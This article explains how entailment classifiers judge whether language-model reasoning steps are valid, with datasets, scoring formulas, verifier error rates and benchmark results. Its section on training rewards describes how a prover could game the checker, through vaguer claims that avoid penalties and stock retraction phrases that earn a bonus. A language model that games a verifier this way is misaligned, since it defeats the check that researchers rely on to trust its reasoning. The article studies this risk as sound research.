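# Entailment classifiers as checkers of reasoning steps, and the shortcuts that let invalid steps pass

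## Entailment classifiers and what it means to check a reasoning step

An entailment classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether one piece of text, the premise, supports another, the conclusion (called the hypothesis in this field's datasets). Researchers devised the task for uses such as question answering and translation, where a program has to recognise the same fact in different wordings. They have since applied these classifiers to explanations and proofs in ordinary language. One language model, the prover, writes out its reasoning, and an entailment classifier, the step verifier, accepts or rejects each step. Whether the verifier's acceptance is a good reason to believe a step depends on what the classifier learned to treat as support, which depends on how people wrote and labelled its training examples.

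### The inference task and its training data

Most datasets label a premise-conclusion pair as entailment if the premise supports the conclusion, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) gives an example whose premise describes a woman talking on the phone next to a dog. The premise entails that she is on the phone and contradicts the claim that she is sleeping. The claim that she is walking her dog is neutral, since the dog may be someone else's. A step verifier mostly needs to separate entailment from the other two labels, because a proof cannot use a conclusion that its premises leave open.

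Poliak traces the task to FraCaS, a set of about 350 problems that linguists wrote by hand in the mid-1990s. The name Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) became established with a competition that PASCAL, a European research network, held in 2005. Its organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, explain in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) how annotators drew pairs from seven applications. For question answering, an annotator took a passage that a search system had returned and combined the question and its answer into a statement. A question about who Ariel Sharon was, for example, became the claim that he was Israel's prime minister. The collection had only 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, each labelled true or false. Overall accuracies were between 50 and 60 percent, and always answering "true" would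 have scored 50.

Neural networks needed far more examples than that. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers wrote the conclusions. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave animals outdoors as the true description, puppies chasing a stick as the possible one, and pets on a couch as the false one. Workers wrote every conclusion to fit a label fixed in advance, and their habits of wording left clues to that label in the conclusion itself.

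For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues had four more people choose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98 percent of these cases, and all five agreed in 58 percent. Agreement was weakest on the neutral label. This matters for checking reasoning steps because the conclusion of an invalid step that looks reasonable is usually neutral.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure on more varied text in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including government reports, telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Only five of the ten appear in the training set, so the test set also measures how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar sources. None of the ten consists of proofs, and the corpus builders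 removed mathematical formulae from the premises by hand. Researchers who use SNLI and MultiNLI mostly call the task natural language inference (NLI) rather than RTE, the name used in the earlier competitions.

### From a sentence pair to a verdict

In 2017, Williams and colleagues used as baselines two models that turned each sentence into a separate vector, or list of numbers, and then compared the two. Current classifiers usually process premise and conclusion together. They join the two into one string with a separator in between. If a step has several premises, these go one after another before the separator. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then computes a vector for every word or word fragment, and each vector draws on all the others. The vector for a word in the conclusion can thus reflect whether the premise contains the same word, a synonym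 or an opposite. A last layer condenses the result into three scores, one per label.

A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With scores zE, zN and zC for entailment, neutral and contradiction, the probability of entailment is

P(entailment) = exp(zE) / (exp(zE) + exp(zN) + exp(zC)).

Scores of 2, 1 and −1 give probabilities of about 0.71 for entailment, 0.26 for neutral and 0.04 for contradiction. The simplest verdict is the most probable label, here entailment. A verifier can instead require the probability of entailment to reach a threshold, and at a threshold of 0.9 this pair fails. Thresholds have been used since the task began. In the 2005 competition, Diana Pérez and Enrique Alfonseca scored each pair by the word sequences its two texts shared, found that 0.157 was the best cut-off on the development pairs, and answered "true" for pairs that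 scored above it.

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the label that people gave to each pair. So the 0.71 above estimates how likely it is that annotators would have chosen "entailment". It is a poor guide to how likely the conclusion is to be true if the premises are. Even a classifier that matched the annotators perfectly might not apply the standard that a proof requires, because the annotators may not have applied it themselves.

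General language models can do the same job when given written instructions. *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025) compares a classifier trained on inference data with a small Llama 3 model given a task description and ten worked examples. The instructions told the model to answer "Entailment" only when absolutely confident, a stricter standard than the crowd workers had to meet.

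### Loose and strict entailment

Linguists and logicians use a strict definition of entailment, under which one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Poliak calls the notion behind the datasets "fuzzier". The organisers of the 2005 challenge decided to count a pair as true even if the inference was only very probable. Their example paired a text about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesús Posadas Ocampo with the conclusion that he died in 1993. They acknowledged that he could in theory have been badly wounded in the shooting and died some months later, in 1994, but they labelled the pair true because the context seemed to imply otherwise. Under the strict definition the label is wrong, because in that situation the text would be true and the conclusion false.

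*The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still defines entailment by whether a typical human reader would infer that the conclusion is "most likely true". The SNLI instructions sound stricter because they ask what is "definitely" true, but they also told workers to use what they knew about the world. One SNLI premise mentions a soccer game with multiple males playing, and its conclusion says that some men are playing a sport. All five annotators chose entailment, although the players might be boys. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and Bowman and colleagues wanted both sentences of a pair to describe the same scene. Otherwise nobody could settle whether "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts a sinking in the Atlantic or reports a different boat. In a proof, there is no photograph to guarantee that two phrases refer to the same thing.

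Annotators also disagree about how likely a conclusion must be to count as entailed. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists this as one of ten sources of disagreement. Annotators who draw the probable inference choose entailment, while those who don't can reasonably choose neutral. The majority then decides the label. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy" and grants that it is reasonable for studying how people draw inferences in everyday language.

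The loose standard is less reasonable for proofs, partly because small doubts add up. Suppose each step of a ten-step argument leaves its conclusion 95 percent likely given its premises. Annotators would pass every step, but if the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) nonetheless used the loose standard for reasoning steps in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. They collected 5,881 steps from explanations of school science questions, and trained their annotators to write conclusions that "a person would typically infer". One step combines the premises that an animal's shell is usually hard and that hard things can be used for protection, and concludes that the shell is usually hard for protection. The premises support only the claim that the shell could be used for protection, not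 that protection is the reason it is hard.

The strict definition also has a drawback. Explanations in ordinary language leave out most of what they rely on, so a judge applying it would reject nearly all of them. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) proposes writing the missing assumption down as a further premise. If the airport text also said that the cardinal died on the day of the shooting, the conclusion would follow strictly. The added premise may still be doubtful, but it is now a sentence that somebody can look up, and the question becomes where it came from.

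### Valid, grounded and sound steps

Sadeddine and Suchanek keep those two matters apart in their definitions, which build on earlier work by Ling and colleagues. A reasoning chain is a sequence of steps that answers a question about a given text, the context C. Step i consists of one or more premises pᵢ¹, …, pᵢⁿ and a single conclusion cᵢ. The step is valid if

pᵢ¹, …, pᵢⁿ ⊢ cᵢ,

where the symbol ⊢ means that the conclusion follows logically from the premises. Whether the premises are true plays no part in this. The step is grounded if every premise comes either from the context or from the conclusion of an earlier step:

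for every j, pᵢʲ ∈ C ∪ {cₖ : k < i}.

A step that is both valid and grounded is sound, and a chain is sound if all its steps are. (Logic textbooks use "sound" differently, for a valid argument whose premises are true.)

Their illustration concerns a video game. According to the context, any game in the Top List was acclaimed by the critics or sold a million units; "Legend of Zelda" is in the Top List; and it was not acclaimed by the critics. Did it sell a million units? It did, because the context rules out the only alternative. A chain can reach the same answer like this:

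| Step | Premises | Conclusion | Valid | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zelda is in the Top List. A game in the Top List was acclaimed by the critics or sold a million units. | Zelda was acclaimed by the critics. | No | Yes |
| 2 | Zelda was acclaimed by the critics. A game that the critics acclaim sells a million units. | Zelda sold a million units. | Yes | No |

Both premises of step 1 are in the context, but an "or" statement doesn't establish which side is true, and the context denies the side that the chain picks. Step 2 is a valid deduction from a rule that the prover made up. Its other premise is false but counts as grounded because it is the conclusion of step 1. This means that once a verifier accepts a bad conclusion, later steps can build on it and each be sound on its own.

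Chains like this do occur. Sadeddine and Suchanek had Llama 2 answer 50 logic puzzles about invented creatures, then labelled its 204 steps by hand. The model answered 80 percent of the puzzles correctly, but only 41 percent of its steps were valid. They also tried accepting every step in a chain whose final answer was right. Only 46 percent of the accepted steps were valid, barely more than the 41 percent from accepting everything, so checking the final answer cannot replace checking the steps.

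The faulty step can look natural, as it did in one puzzle given to Llama 3. The context included the facts that Sam is a tumpus and that every wumpus, brimpus and gorpus is a tumpus. The model concluded that Sam must be a wumpus, a brimpus or a gorpus. That reverses the rule, since other things may be tumpuses too. The model's chain ended with the claim that Sam is a wumpus, which is true and follows from the context by another route that it never took.

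An entailment classifier can test both properties. To test validity, it checks whether the step's premises entail its conclusion. To test groundedness, it checks whether some sentence of the context, or some earlier conclusion, entails the premise in question. Comparing strings would not work, because a prover often rephrases what it uses. World knowledge can interfere with either test. The two researchers built a system that splits steps into simple statements, compares them with an entailment model and leaves the rest to a logic program. It accepted the argument that Djokovic is a professional tennis player because he is an athlete and all professional tennis players are athletes. The entailment model had inferred "tennis player" directly from "athlete", probably, they suggest, because the conclusion is true in the real world.

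### Counting a verifier's errors

A verifier can err by accepting an invalid step or by rejecting a valid one. Suppose it receives 100 steps, 60 valid and 40 invalid, and accepts 54 of the valid ones and 10 of the invalid ones. Its precision, the share of accepted steps that are valid, is 54 out of 64, or 84 percent. Its recall, the share of valid steps it accepts, is 54 out of 60, or 90 percent. Its false acceptance rate, the share of invalid steps it accepts, is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. Raising the acceptance threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and usually lowers recall too.

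Precision depends on what share of the prover's steps are valid. If the same verifier checks 100 steps of which only 20 are valid, and its recall and false acceptance rate stay the same, it will accept 18 valid steps and 20 invalid ones. Its precision drops to 47 percent. In the chains that Sadeddine and Suchanek collected from three language models, the share of valid steps ranged from 41 to 70 percent, so precision measured on one prover's steps is a poor guide to precision on another's.

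They treat accepting a bad step as the worse error, since it means "greenlighting an unsound step", and accordingly report a score called F0.5 that weights precision above recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

A verifier with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 has an F0.5 score of 0.82, while one with precision 0.6 and recall 0.9 scores 0.64. In the tests, entailment models used directly as verifiers tended to have high recall but low precision, so they accepted many bad steps.

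The case for this weighting is strongest when the verifier filters a prover's steps. Suppose the prover tries candidate steps until one passes, and a fifth of its candidates are valid. If the verifier never accepts an invalid step, the prover needs about 6 attempts on average at 90 percent recall and about 11 at 45 percent. The lower recall uses more computing time, but every accepted step is still valid. If the verifier instead has 90 percent recall and a false acceptance rate of 25 percent, the prover needs fewer than three attempts on average, but more than half of the steps it keeps are invalid. Repeated attempts make the problem worse when the prover can find no valid step. If each invalid candidate has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will pass in 64 independent attempts.

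Verifier errors matter more during training, because if acceptance earns the prover a reward, the training algorithm makes whatever the verifier accepted more frequent. If the accepted invalid steps share a feature, the prover will write more steps with that feature, and the verifier's false acceptance rate will rise because the errors it checks are now mainly ones it is bad at detecting. False rejections also do damage by steering the prover away from good steps, and a verifier that consistently rejects one valid form of argument can block every proof that needs it. But a prover can often find another valid route to the same conclusion, whereas nothing later in the process corrects an invalid step that has been rewarded. Sadeddine and Suchanek's figures cannot confirm this argument about incentives, because they come from a fixed set of steps that no prover had adapted to the verifier.

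## How systems use entailment scores to accept or reject steps

Systems that write proofs in ordinary language use a verifier's score in three ways. They can discard every candidate step that scores below a threshold, rank the candidates and keep the highest-scoring one, or use the score as a reward while training the prover. The same classifier can serve all three purposes, but its errors have different consequences in each.

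### Scoring the premises and the inference separately

A step can fail because a premise is false or because the conclusion does not follow. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) scores these two faults separately. The system answers multiple-choice questions. It turns each option into a statement, then tries to prove the statement by generating premises that would support it. For "A paperclip is made of metal", one candidate proof uses the premises that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal.

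Entailer first estimates separately whether each premise is true, giving "A paperclip is made of steel" a score of 0.995. It then estimates whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, which gives 0.998. Each score is the probability that the model answers "true" rather than "false". If any score falls below 0.5, Entailer discards the candidate. Otherwise it multiplies the scores. If "Steel is a metal" scored 0.99, the product would be 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.998, or about 0.98. In its strongest configuration, the system generates six candidates for each answer option and keeps the one with the highest product.

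With separate scores, the argument that dogs can fly because dogs are animals and animals can fly should do well on entailment but fail on its second premise. Entailer also produced the opposite case, an argument that new leaves begin to grow during fall because old leaves begin to fall then and new leaves begin to grow. Both premises are acceptable, but they don't establish that the new leaves grow in the fall.

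The premise score measures what Tafjord and colleagues call the model's belief, which is whether the model answers yes when asked if the premise is true. It does not measure groundedness, because there is no given text to compare the premise with. The same 11-billion-parameter model writes and scores the premises, so one misconception can lead it to write a false premise and then score it highly. For example, Entailer generated an argument that plants grow closer together in a desert, based on the premise that they crowd together to conserve water.

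Six annotators from the researchers' institute compared Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations by Macaw, a question-answering system that does not check its explanations this way. They did not know which system had written which. The annotators judged that over 70 percent of Entailer's conclusions clearly followed from the premises, against 34 percent of Macaw's. Every Entailer step had already passed the filter, and the explanations for all 100 questions were of correct answers. The share of doubtful steps is probably higher in proofs of wrong answers.

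### Where the invalid training steps come from

A verifier needs examples of both valid and invalid steps to learn the difference. EntailmentBank, Dalvi and colleagues' collection of proof trees, has only valid ones. Tafjord and colleagues therefore had an early version of Entailer generate proofs of the wrong answers to EntailmentBank's 1,313 training questions. In one of these proofs, a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowd workers labelled 3,673 of the proofs, judging each premise and, separately, whether the conclusion would follow if they were convinced of the premises.

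These are a model's own mistakes, so they resemble the ones the verifier will check. But the invalid steps all lead to wrong answers, while the steps in EntailmentBank lead to right ones, so a classifier could lower its training error by scoring whether the conclusion is true instead of whether the inference is valid. Steps like the one about the rabbit help prevent this, because their inference is valid but their conclusion is false.

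Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, avoided the cost of labelling. Their system, NLProofS, has a prover and a separate verifier, which they made by further training RoBERTa, a general-purpose text model. The valid examples are human-written steps, and a program makes the invalid ones by altering them. Applied to the paperclip step, the alterations would look like this:

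| Alteration | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None (valid) | A paperclip is made of steel. Steel is a metal. | A paperclip is made of metal. |
| Remove a premise | A paperclip is made of steel. | A paperclip is made of metal. |
| Replace a premise | A paperclip is made of steel. Steel is used for building bridges. | A paperclip is made of metal. |
| Copy a premise | A paperclip is made of steel. Steel is a metal. | A paperclip is made of steel. |
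| Negate the conclusion | A paperclip is made of steel. Steel is a metal. | A paperclip is not made of metal. |

The program finds the replacement premise with BM25, a search method that ranks sentences by shared words, so the new premise tends to look relevant. Yang and colleagues copied premises only for EntailmentBank and negated conclusions only for RuleTaker, a set of logic puzzles in English generated from templates.

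These labels are not always right. Most readers would accept that a steel paperclip is made of metal without being told that steel is a metal, yet the program marks the shortened step as invalid. It also marks the copied step as invalid, though Yang and colleagues describe such steps as "technically valid but not useful". Their verifier's score therefore reflects a mixture of validity and usefulness. None of the alterations reverses a rule, as Llama 3 did in the puzzle about Sam the tumpus, so the verifier is not trained directly on that error.

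NLProofS needs a verifier because its prover is given the statement it has to prove and can generate conclusions that match it without support from the premises. In one example, the statement to prove is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a moon phase occurs 28 days after the last time it occurred. An earlier system without a verifier generated the conclusion that the next new moon would occur 28 days after June 2, although neither premise mentions June. NLProofS concluded that it would occur 28 days after the last new moon.

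In NLProofS, the verifier takes the premises in random order, followed by the conclusion, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The system averages this score with the probability that the prover gave to the step. If the prover gave the June conclusion 0.9 and the verifier gave it 0.1, the average would be 0.5. A more cautious conclusion with 0.6 from the prover and 0.9 from the verifier would average 0.75, so the system would prefer it.

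Yang and colleagues labelled 100 steps from each of three systems by hand. They judged 43 percent valid for the earlier system, 65 percent for their own prover alone, and 77 percent for the prover with the verifier and a search over alternative proofs. The gain from 65 to 77 percent is a little under twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Filtering and ranking

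*NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) relies more heavily on filtering because every proof it builds must end in a collection of about 9,000 science facts. Entailment classifiers decide whether a stored fact supports a statement and whether two premises together support a conclusion. For the second decision, a candidate must pass two classifiers of different design and a check, much like Entailer's, on the truth of each premise. The main text gives the threshold as 0.5, while an appendix gives 0.7 for entailment. Weir and colleagues chose the entailment threshold by testing about 300 combinations of settings. When it was too low, the system accepted many bad proofs, and when it was too high, the system found no proofs.

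The system considers about 120 candidates for every statement it tries to break down, so even a low false acceptance rate lets some invalid steps through. Most valid candidates then fail because nothing in the collection supports their premises, so an invalid one may be all that is left. An off-the-shelf entailment classifier accepted too many bad steps to be useful for matching statements to facts, so the researchers trained their own on science questions.

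Some false statements still passed. NELLIE "proved" that planting a tree will have a negative effect on an ecosystem from the premises that planting trees is a human activity and that human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. It also "proved" that cutting wood with a saw requires light, using the stored fact that seeing requires light. Weir and colleagues inspected 50 proofs of correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable.

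A ranking uses only the order of the scores, so a classifier that overrates every step by the same amount does no harm there, though in a filter it would let bad steps through. But a ranking always produces a winner, even if every candidate is invalid. The rule for combining scores also affects which candidate wins. Entailer multiplies them, so a doubtful inference (0.6) from two premises scored at 0.99 gets 0.59 and beats a good inference (0.95) from premises scored at 0.75 and 0.8, which gets 0.57. NELLIE and NLProofS instead give a proof the score of its weakest part, so a long proof's score does not fall as small doubts add up over its steps.

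A ranking error can also change the final answer, because Entailer picks the option with the highest-scoring proof. On 51 of 500 test questions, it chose a wrong option although the same model picked the right one when asked directly. Tafjord and colleagues traced 47 percent of these cases to faulty reasoning, 33 percent to a false premise, and 20 percent to flaws in the questions.

A verifier adds more to a ranking when there are false claims to reject. On EntailmentBank, where every target statement is provable, NLProofS reproduced the human proof exactly in 33.3 percent of cases using both the prover's and the verifier's scores. It reached 31.9 percent with the prover's score alone and 29.7 percent with the verifier's score alone, compared with 31.8 percent for the prover without any search. Exact matching counts a valid proof as wrong if it differs from the human one. On RuleTaker, which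 includes statements that are false or unprovable, removing the verifier's score cut answer accuracy from 99.3 to 67.0 percent. The prover had never seen an invalid step in training, so its own score did not help identify bad proofs.

### Small classifiers and language models as judges

The number of entailment calls limits which models can judge the steps. Entailer took about 80 seconds to answer a four-option question with one-level proofs, and about 360 seconds with proofs of up to three levels. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, point out that such a search makes hundreds of entailment calls per question. They considered GPT-4 too large and slow for this, so they trained a small classifier to imitate its judgements.

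Small classifiers can also judge better than larger models on some tasks. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) tested several models on whether a Wikipedia paragraph supports a reasoning step. A classifier based on T5 outperformed the other, much larger models at this yes-or-no task. It did badly on complex logical structures, apparently because its training data consisted of simple factual claims. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) add that most inference datasets have short premises, so they rarely require a model to combine many facts.

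An off-the-shelf entailment classifier still suits small, well-defined comparisons. *MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the premise into the conclusion through a series of small edits, and the classifier labels each edit. To judge whole reasoning steps, *SAFE* (2026) uses a language model as the verifier. Besides a verdict, it returns a diagnosis of the error and advice for correcting it, which the prover uses to revise the step, whereas an entailment classifier returns only three probabilities. Other systems, such as *VeriCoT* (2026), translate steps into logical formulas for symbolic checking.

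*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both a language model and an entailment classifier to judge steps. Its prover answers questions that need several pieces of evidence, searching Wikipedia between steps. For each step, the language model GPT-4.1-mini checks that the step is about the right subject and relation, that the prover is justified if it calls the question unanswerable, and that the retrieved page concerns the right subject. It then copies out a relevant quotation of 5 to 20 words, and the entailment classifier compares only this quotation with the step's claim. The step passes if the quotation entails the claim. A neutral result means that a linking fact is missing, and a contradiction means that the evidence conflicts with the claim. If a final answer has no quotation of its own, the classifier tests it against evidence from earlier steps.

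There is little evidence that combining a language model with an entailment classifier works better than using either alone. On 181 hand-labelled steps, StepGap reached an F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, of 72.0 for spotting faulty steps. A version that used only the language model reached 70.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the entailment classifier alone reached 61.7. About 59 percent of the steps were faulty, so a checker that rejected everything would score about 74. StepGap missed 27 percent of the faulty steps, and its precision of 71 percent implies that it rejected roughly four in ten of the good ones.

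Cost is less of an obstacle than it was with GPT-4. A training run called the checker about 72,000 times for about $22, or about 0.03 cents per call. At that price, a search with 500 calls per question would cost 15 cents per question, or about $1,500 for a test set of 10,000. Ji and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate the checker. It reached 87 percent of the checker's F1 score and needs no calls to an outside service.

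### Scores as a training reward

In training, a wrong score changes the prover itself. The simplest reward that Ji and colleagues tried gives 1 for a correct final answer, 0.2 for each step the checker passes and nothing for a faulty step, so five accepted steps earn as much as a correct answer. They trained two models with this reward, in three runs each. Qwen2.5-7B answered 31.0 percent of questions correctly, compared with 32.1 percent when only correct answers were rewarded. Llama-3.1-8B answered 19.2 percent correctly, compared with 28.1 percent.

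Their full reward deducts 0.05 for a missing link and 0.10 for irrelevant evidence, but adds 0.05 when the checker finds a contradiction. It includes this bonus because a prover can avoid a penalty for contradictions by making vaguer claims. When the researchers penalised contradictions, the prover produced fewer of them, but its claims became harder to check and the evidence supported its answers less often. The prover earns a further 0.15 for retracting a contradicted claim and 0.10 for searching again after the other faults, and loses 0.15 if it ignores a fault.

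With this reward, Qwen rose to 35.4 percent, while Llama reached only 25.4 percent, below its result without any checker. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to reward sizes that they had tuned on Qwen. Their program detects a retraction by looking for a changed claim together with phrases such as "actually", "wait" and "I was wrong", and they acknowledge that a prover could learn to use these phrases to get the bonus. They did not observe this in runs of 200 iterations, but they warn that it could appear in longer training.

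## Steps that need several premises at once

SNLI and MultiNLI pair one premise text with one conclusion. A proof step usually has two or three premises, and its conclusion often follows only from all of them together. The benchmark of Sadeddine and Suchanek contains this step, from a puzzle that a program generated:

- Premise 1: If someone is kind then they are red.
- Premise 2: Harry is kind.
- Conclusion: Harry is red.

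Premise 1 would also be true if Harry were unkind and blue, so it doesn't establish the conclusion. Premise 2 doesn't either, because without the rule a kind Harry could be any colour. Together, they rule out every case in which he is not red. A classifier that compares each premise with the conclusion separately should correctly answer "neutral" both times, but those answers don't show whether the step is valid.

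### Joining the premises or scoring them singly

A verifier can join a step's premises p₁, …, pₙ into one text and score that text against the conclusion c:

joint score = P(entailment | p₁ p₂ … pₙ, c).

Alternatively, it can score each premise on its own and keep the best result:

maximum score = maxⱼ P(entailment | pⱼ, c).

Suppose a classifier gives "Harry is red" a score of 0.04 from the first premise, 0.06 from the second and 0.97 from both together. A verifier that uses the highest single-premise score gets 0.06 and rejects a valid step, even though the joint score would pass any reasonable threshold. A better classifier would not help, because each premise alone should get a low score.

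If one premise strictly entails a conclusion, so does any set of premises that includes it. Scoring a step by the highest entailment score from any single premise would therefore never let an invalid step through if the classifier were perfect. But it would pass only steps in which one premise alone establishes the conclusion, and in a proof many such steps just repeat a premise. With an imperfect classifier, each additional premise also gives an invalid step another chance to pass. If each of four irrelevant premises has an independent 5 percent chance of a wrongly high score, the step has about a 19 percent chance of passing.

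The maximum suits groundedness, since one matching sentence is enough to ground a premise. Sadeddine and Suchanek tested groundedness by comparing a premise with one sentence at a time and with the whole context joined together, and neither method was consistently better. A validity check needs all the premises together, and systems that use a logic solver combine them too. *LogicTrack* (2026), for example, translates everything a step relies on into one conjunction of formulas before the solver tests the conclusion.

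*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared joint and pairwise scoring on PRMBench and DeltaBench, two collections of reasoning chains with labelled errors. It measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the sound and the unsound steps. When the language model GPT-4o-mini judged whether all preceding claims together entailed the next one, it scored 0.60 on PRMBench and 0.70 on DeltaBench. Four methods that compare claims in pairs scored between 0.47 and 0.57 on PRMBench and between 0.42 and 0.57 on DeltaBench. A method that gave every step the same verdict would also score 0.42 on DeltaBench.

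With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, joint scoring kept its lead on PRMBench but not on DeltaBench, where it scored 0.51 and the pairwise methods scored 0.46 to 0.53. Giving a model all the premises together helps only if it can combine them. The pairwise methods may also differ from the joint one in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pairing.

### Four captions for one photograph

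Human judgements give a cleaner measurement because they do not depend on how good any model is. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017) presents a dataset of 10,000 items called Multiple Premise Entailment. Each item's premises are four captions that different people wrote for the same photograph. The conclusion is a shortened caption of that photograph or of an unrelated one. The researchers kept only conclusions that shared at most half of their content words with the premises, so that copying could not explain an entailment.

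Five crowd workers judged each conclusion against all four captions together. For the 1,000 development items, Lai and colleagues also collected a label for each caption on its own. None of the four single labels matched the joint label in 21.8 percent of these items, and all four matched in only 9.8 percent. In one item, the four captions of a football game describe a player in a red uniform in front of other players, a player facing two others, a player in a red shirt, and a defensive player waiting for the snap. Each caption alone leaves open whether "the team" is waiting, but annotators who saw all four together concluded that it is.

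Voting among the four single-caption labels usually gives the wrong joint label. Taking the label that at least three captions share is right for 34.6 percent of the items. A second rule, which answers "entailment" if more captions entail the conclusion than contradict it, "contradiction" if more contradict it, and "neutral" if they tie, is right for 41.7 percent. About 42 percent of the training items are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would probably do as well. Since the votes use human labels, a perfect single-premise classifier would do no better under these rules.

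Unlike the premises of a proof, however, the captions are overlapping reports of one scene, and annotators combined them by imagining it. In one item, four captions describe a couple eating ice cream in a park, and the conclusion mentions a shirtless man sitting. No caption contradicts this, but the joint label is contradiction, on the grounds that somebody would have mentioned a missing shirt. In a proof, premises that do not mention shirts would leave the question open. A classifier trained on these items would learn to combine evidence, but it would also learn to reject a conclusion because the premises omit a notable detail, which is invalid in a proof.

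Lai and colleagues also tested neural networks of the time. One scored each caption against the conclusion and added up the scores, while the others read the four captions as one text. After training on SNLI alone, the network that added up scores did best, with 55.9 percent accuracy against 52.6 and 55.0. After training on both datasets, it reached 60.0 percent. The best result was then 64.0 percent, from a network that read the joined text and used attention, which links each word of the conclusion to particular words in the premises.

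Joining the premises therefore helped only once the training data included joint items. The average premise has 14 words in SNLI and 53 in the new dataset. The networks trained only on SNLI also recognised just 8 to 22 percent of neutral items, which would be a serious weakness in a step verifier.

### A benchmark of 5,194 steps

Today's classifiers are much stronger, and Sadeddine and Suchanek tested one on actual reasoning steps. Their benchmark has 1,409 chains with 5,194 steps from four sources. The original chains in two of these, ProofWriter and EntailmentBank, had only valid steps, so the researchers altered some of them. They negated a premise or the conclusion, or replaced one with an irrelevant sentence, which they call a hallucination. In ProofWriter, they also deleted premises. For the other two sources, the invented-creature puzzles of ProntoQA and the more varied problems of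 FOLIO, three language models wrote the chains. The researchers then judged by hand whether each conclusion followed from its premises, and they agreed with each other 98.6 percent of the time.

They tested three entailment models directly: DeBERTa, the classifier trained on inference data; the small Llama 3 model with written instructions; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which generally did worse than Llama 3. The table gives the first two models' results on EntailmentBank and FOLIO. The false acceptance rates are not in the original but are derived from the other columns.

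| Steps | Number | Valid | DeBERTa precision | DeBERTa recall | DeBERTa false acceptance | Llama 3 precision | Llama 3 recall | Llama 3 false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, negation | 393 | 47% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 23% | 0.67 | 0.99 | 43% |
| EntailmentBank, hallucination | 387 | 52% | 0.74 | 0.87 | 33% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 71% |
| FOLIO, written by Mixtral | 455 | 60% | 0.74 | 0.59 | 31% | 0.66 | 0.88 | 68% |
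| FOLIO, written by Llama 2 | 653 | 51% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 28% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 66% |
| FOLIO, written by Llama 3 | 606 | 67% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 38% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 63% |

The hallucination row serves as an example of the derivation. Of every 100 steps, 52 are valid and 48 are not. With a recall of 0.87, the DeBERTa classifier accepts about 45 of the valid ones. Its precision of 0.74 means that these 45 make up 74 percent of everything it accepts. It must therefore accept about 61 steps in all, including 16 invalid ones, and 16 out of 48 is a third. In general,

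false acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × valid share / invalid share.

The precision in this row has a margin of 0.03 either way, which puts the false acceptance rate between 28 and 39 percent. In a manual error analysis, Sadeddine and Suchanek found 75 invalid steps that DeBERTa accepted among the 606 FOLIO steps written by Llama 3. About 200 of the 606 are invalid, so DeBERTa accepted about 38 percent of the invalid steps. The formula gives the same rate, which supports the method.

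DeBERTa accepts a third of the invalid steps, which is poor for a verifier, and on the FOLIO steps it also rejects 31 to 41 percent of the valid ones. On the FOLIO steps that Llama 3 wrote, DeBERTa accepts 62 percent of the valid steps and 38 percent of the invalid ones, so its approval is only weak evidence that a step is valid. Llama 3 as a verifier rarely rejects a valid step, but it accepts about two-thirds of the invalid steps in every row except the negated ones, despite instructions to answer "Entailment" only when absolutely confident.

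DeBERTa has its highest F0.5 scores on EntailmentBank, which Sadeddine and Suchanek describe as designed with natural language inference in mind. On ProofWriter, whose steps resemble the one about Harry, DeBERTa recognises only 26 to 29 percent of the valid steps, while Llama 3 recognises 87 or 88 percent. ProofWriter's sentences are odd in content as well as logically demanding, so combining premises may not be the only difficulty.

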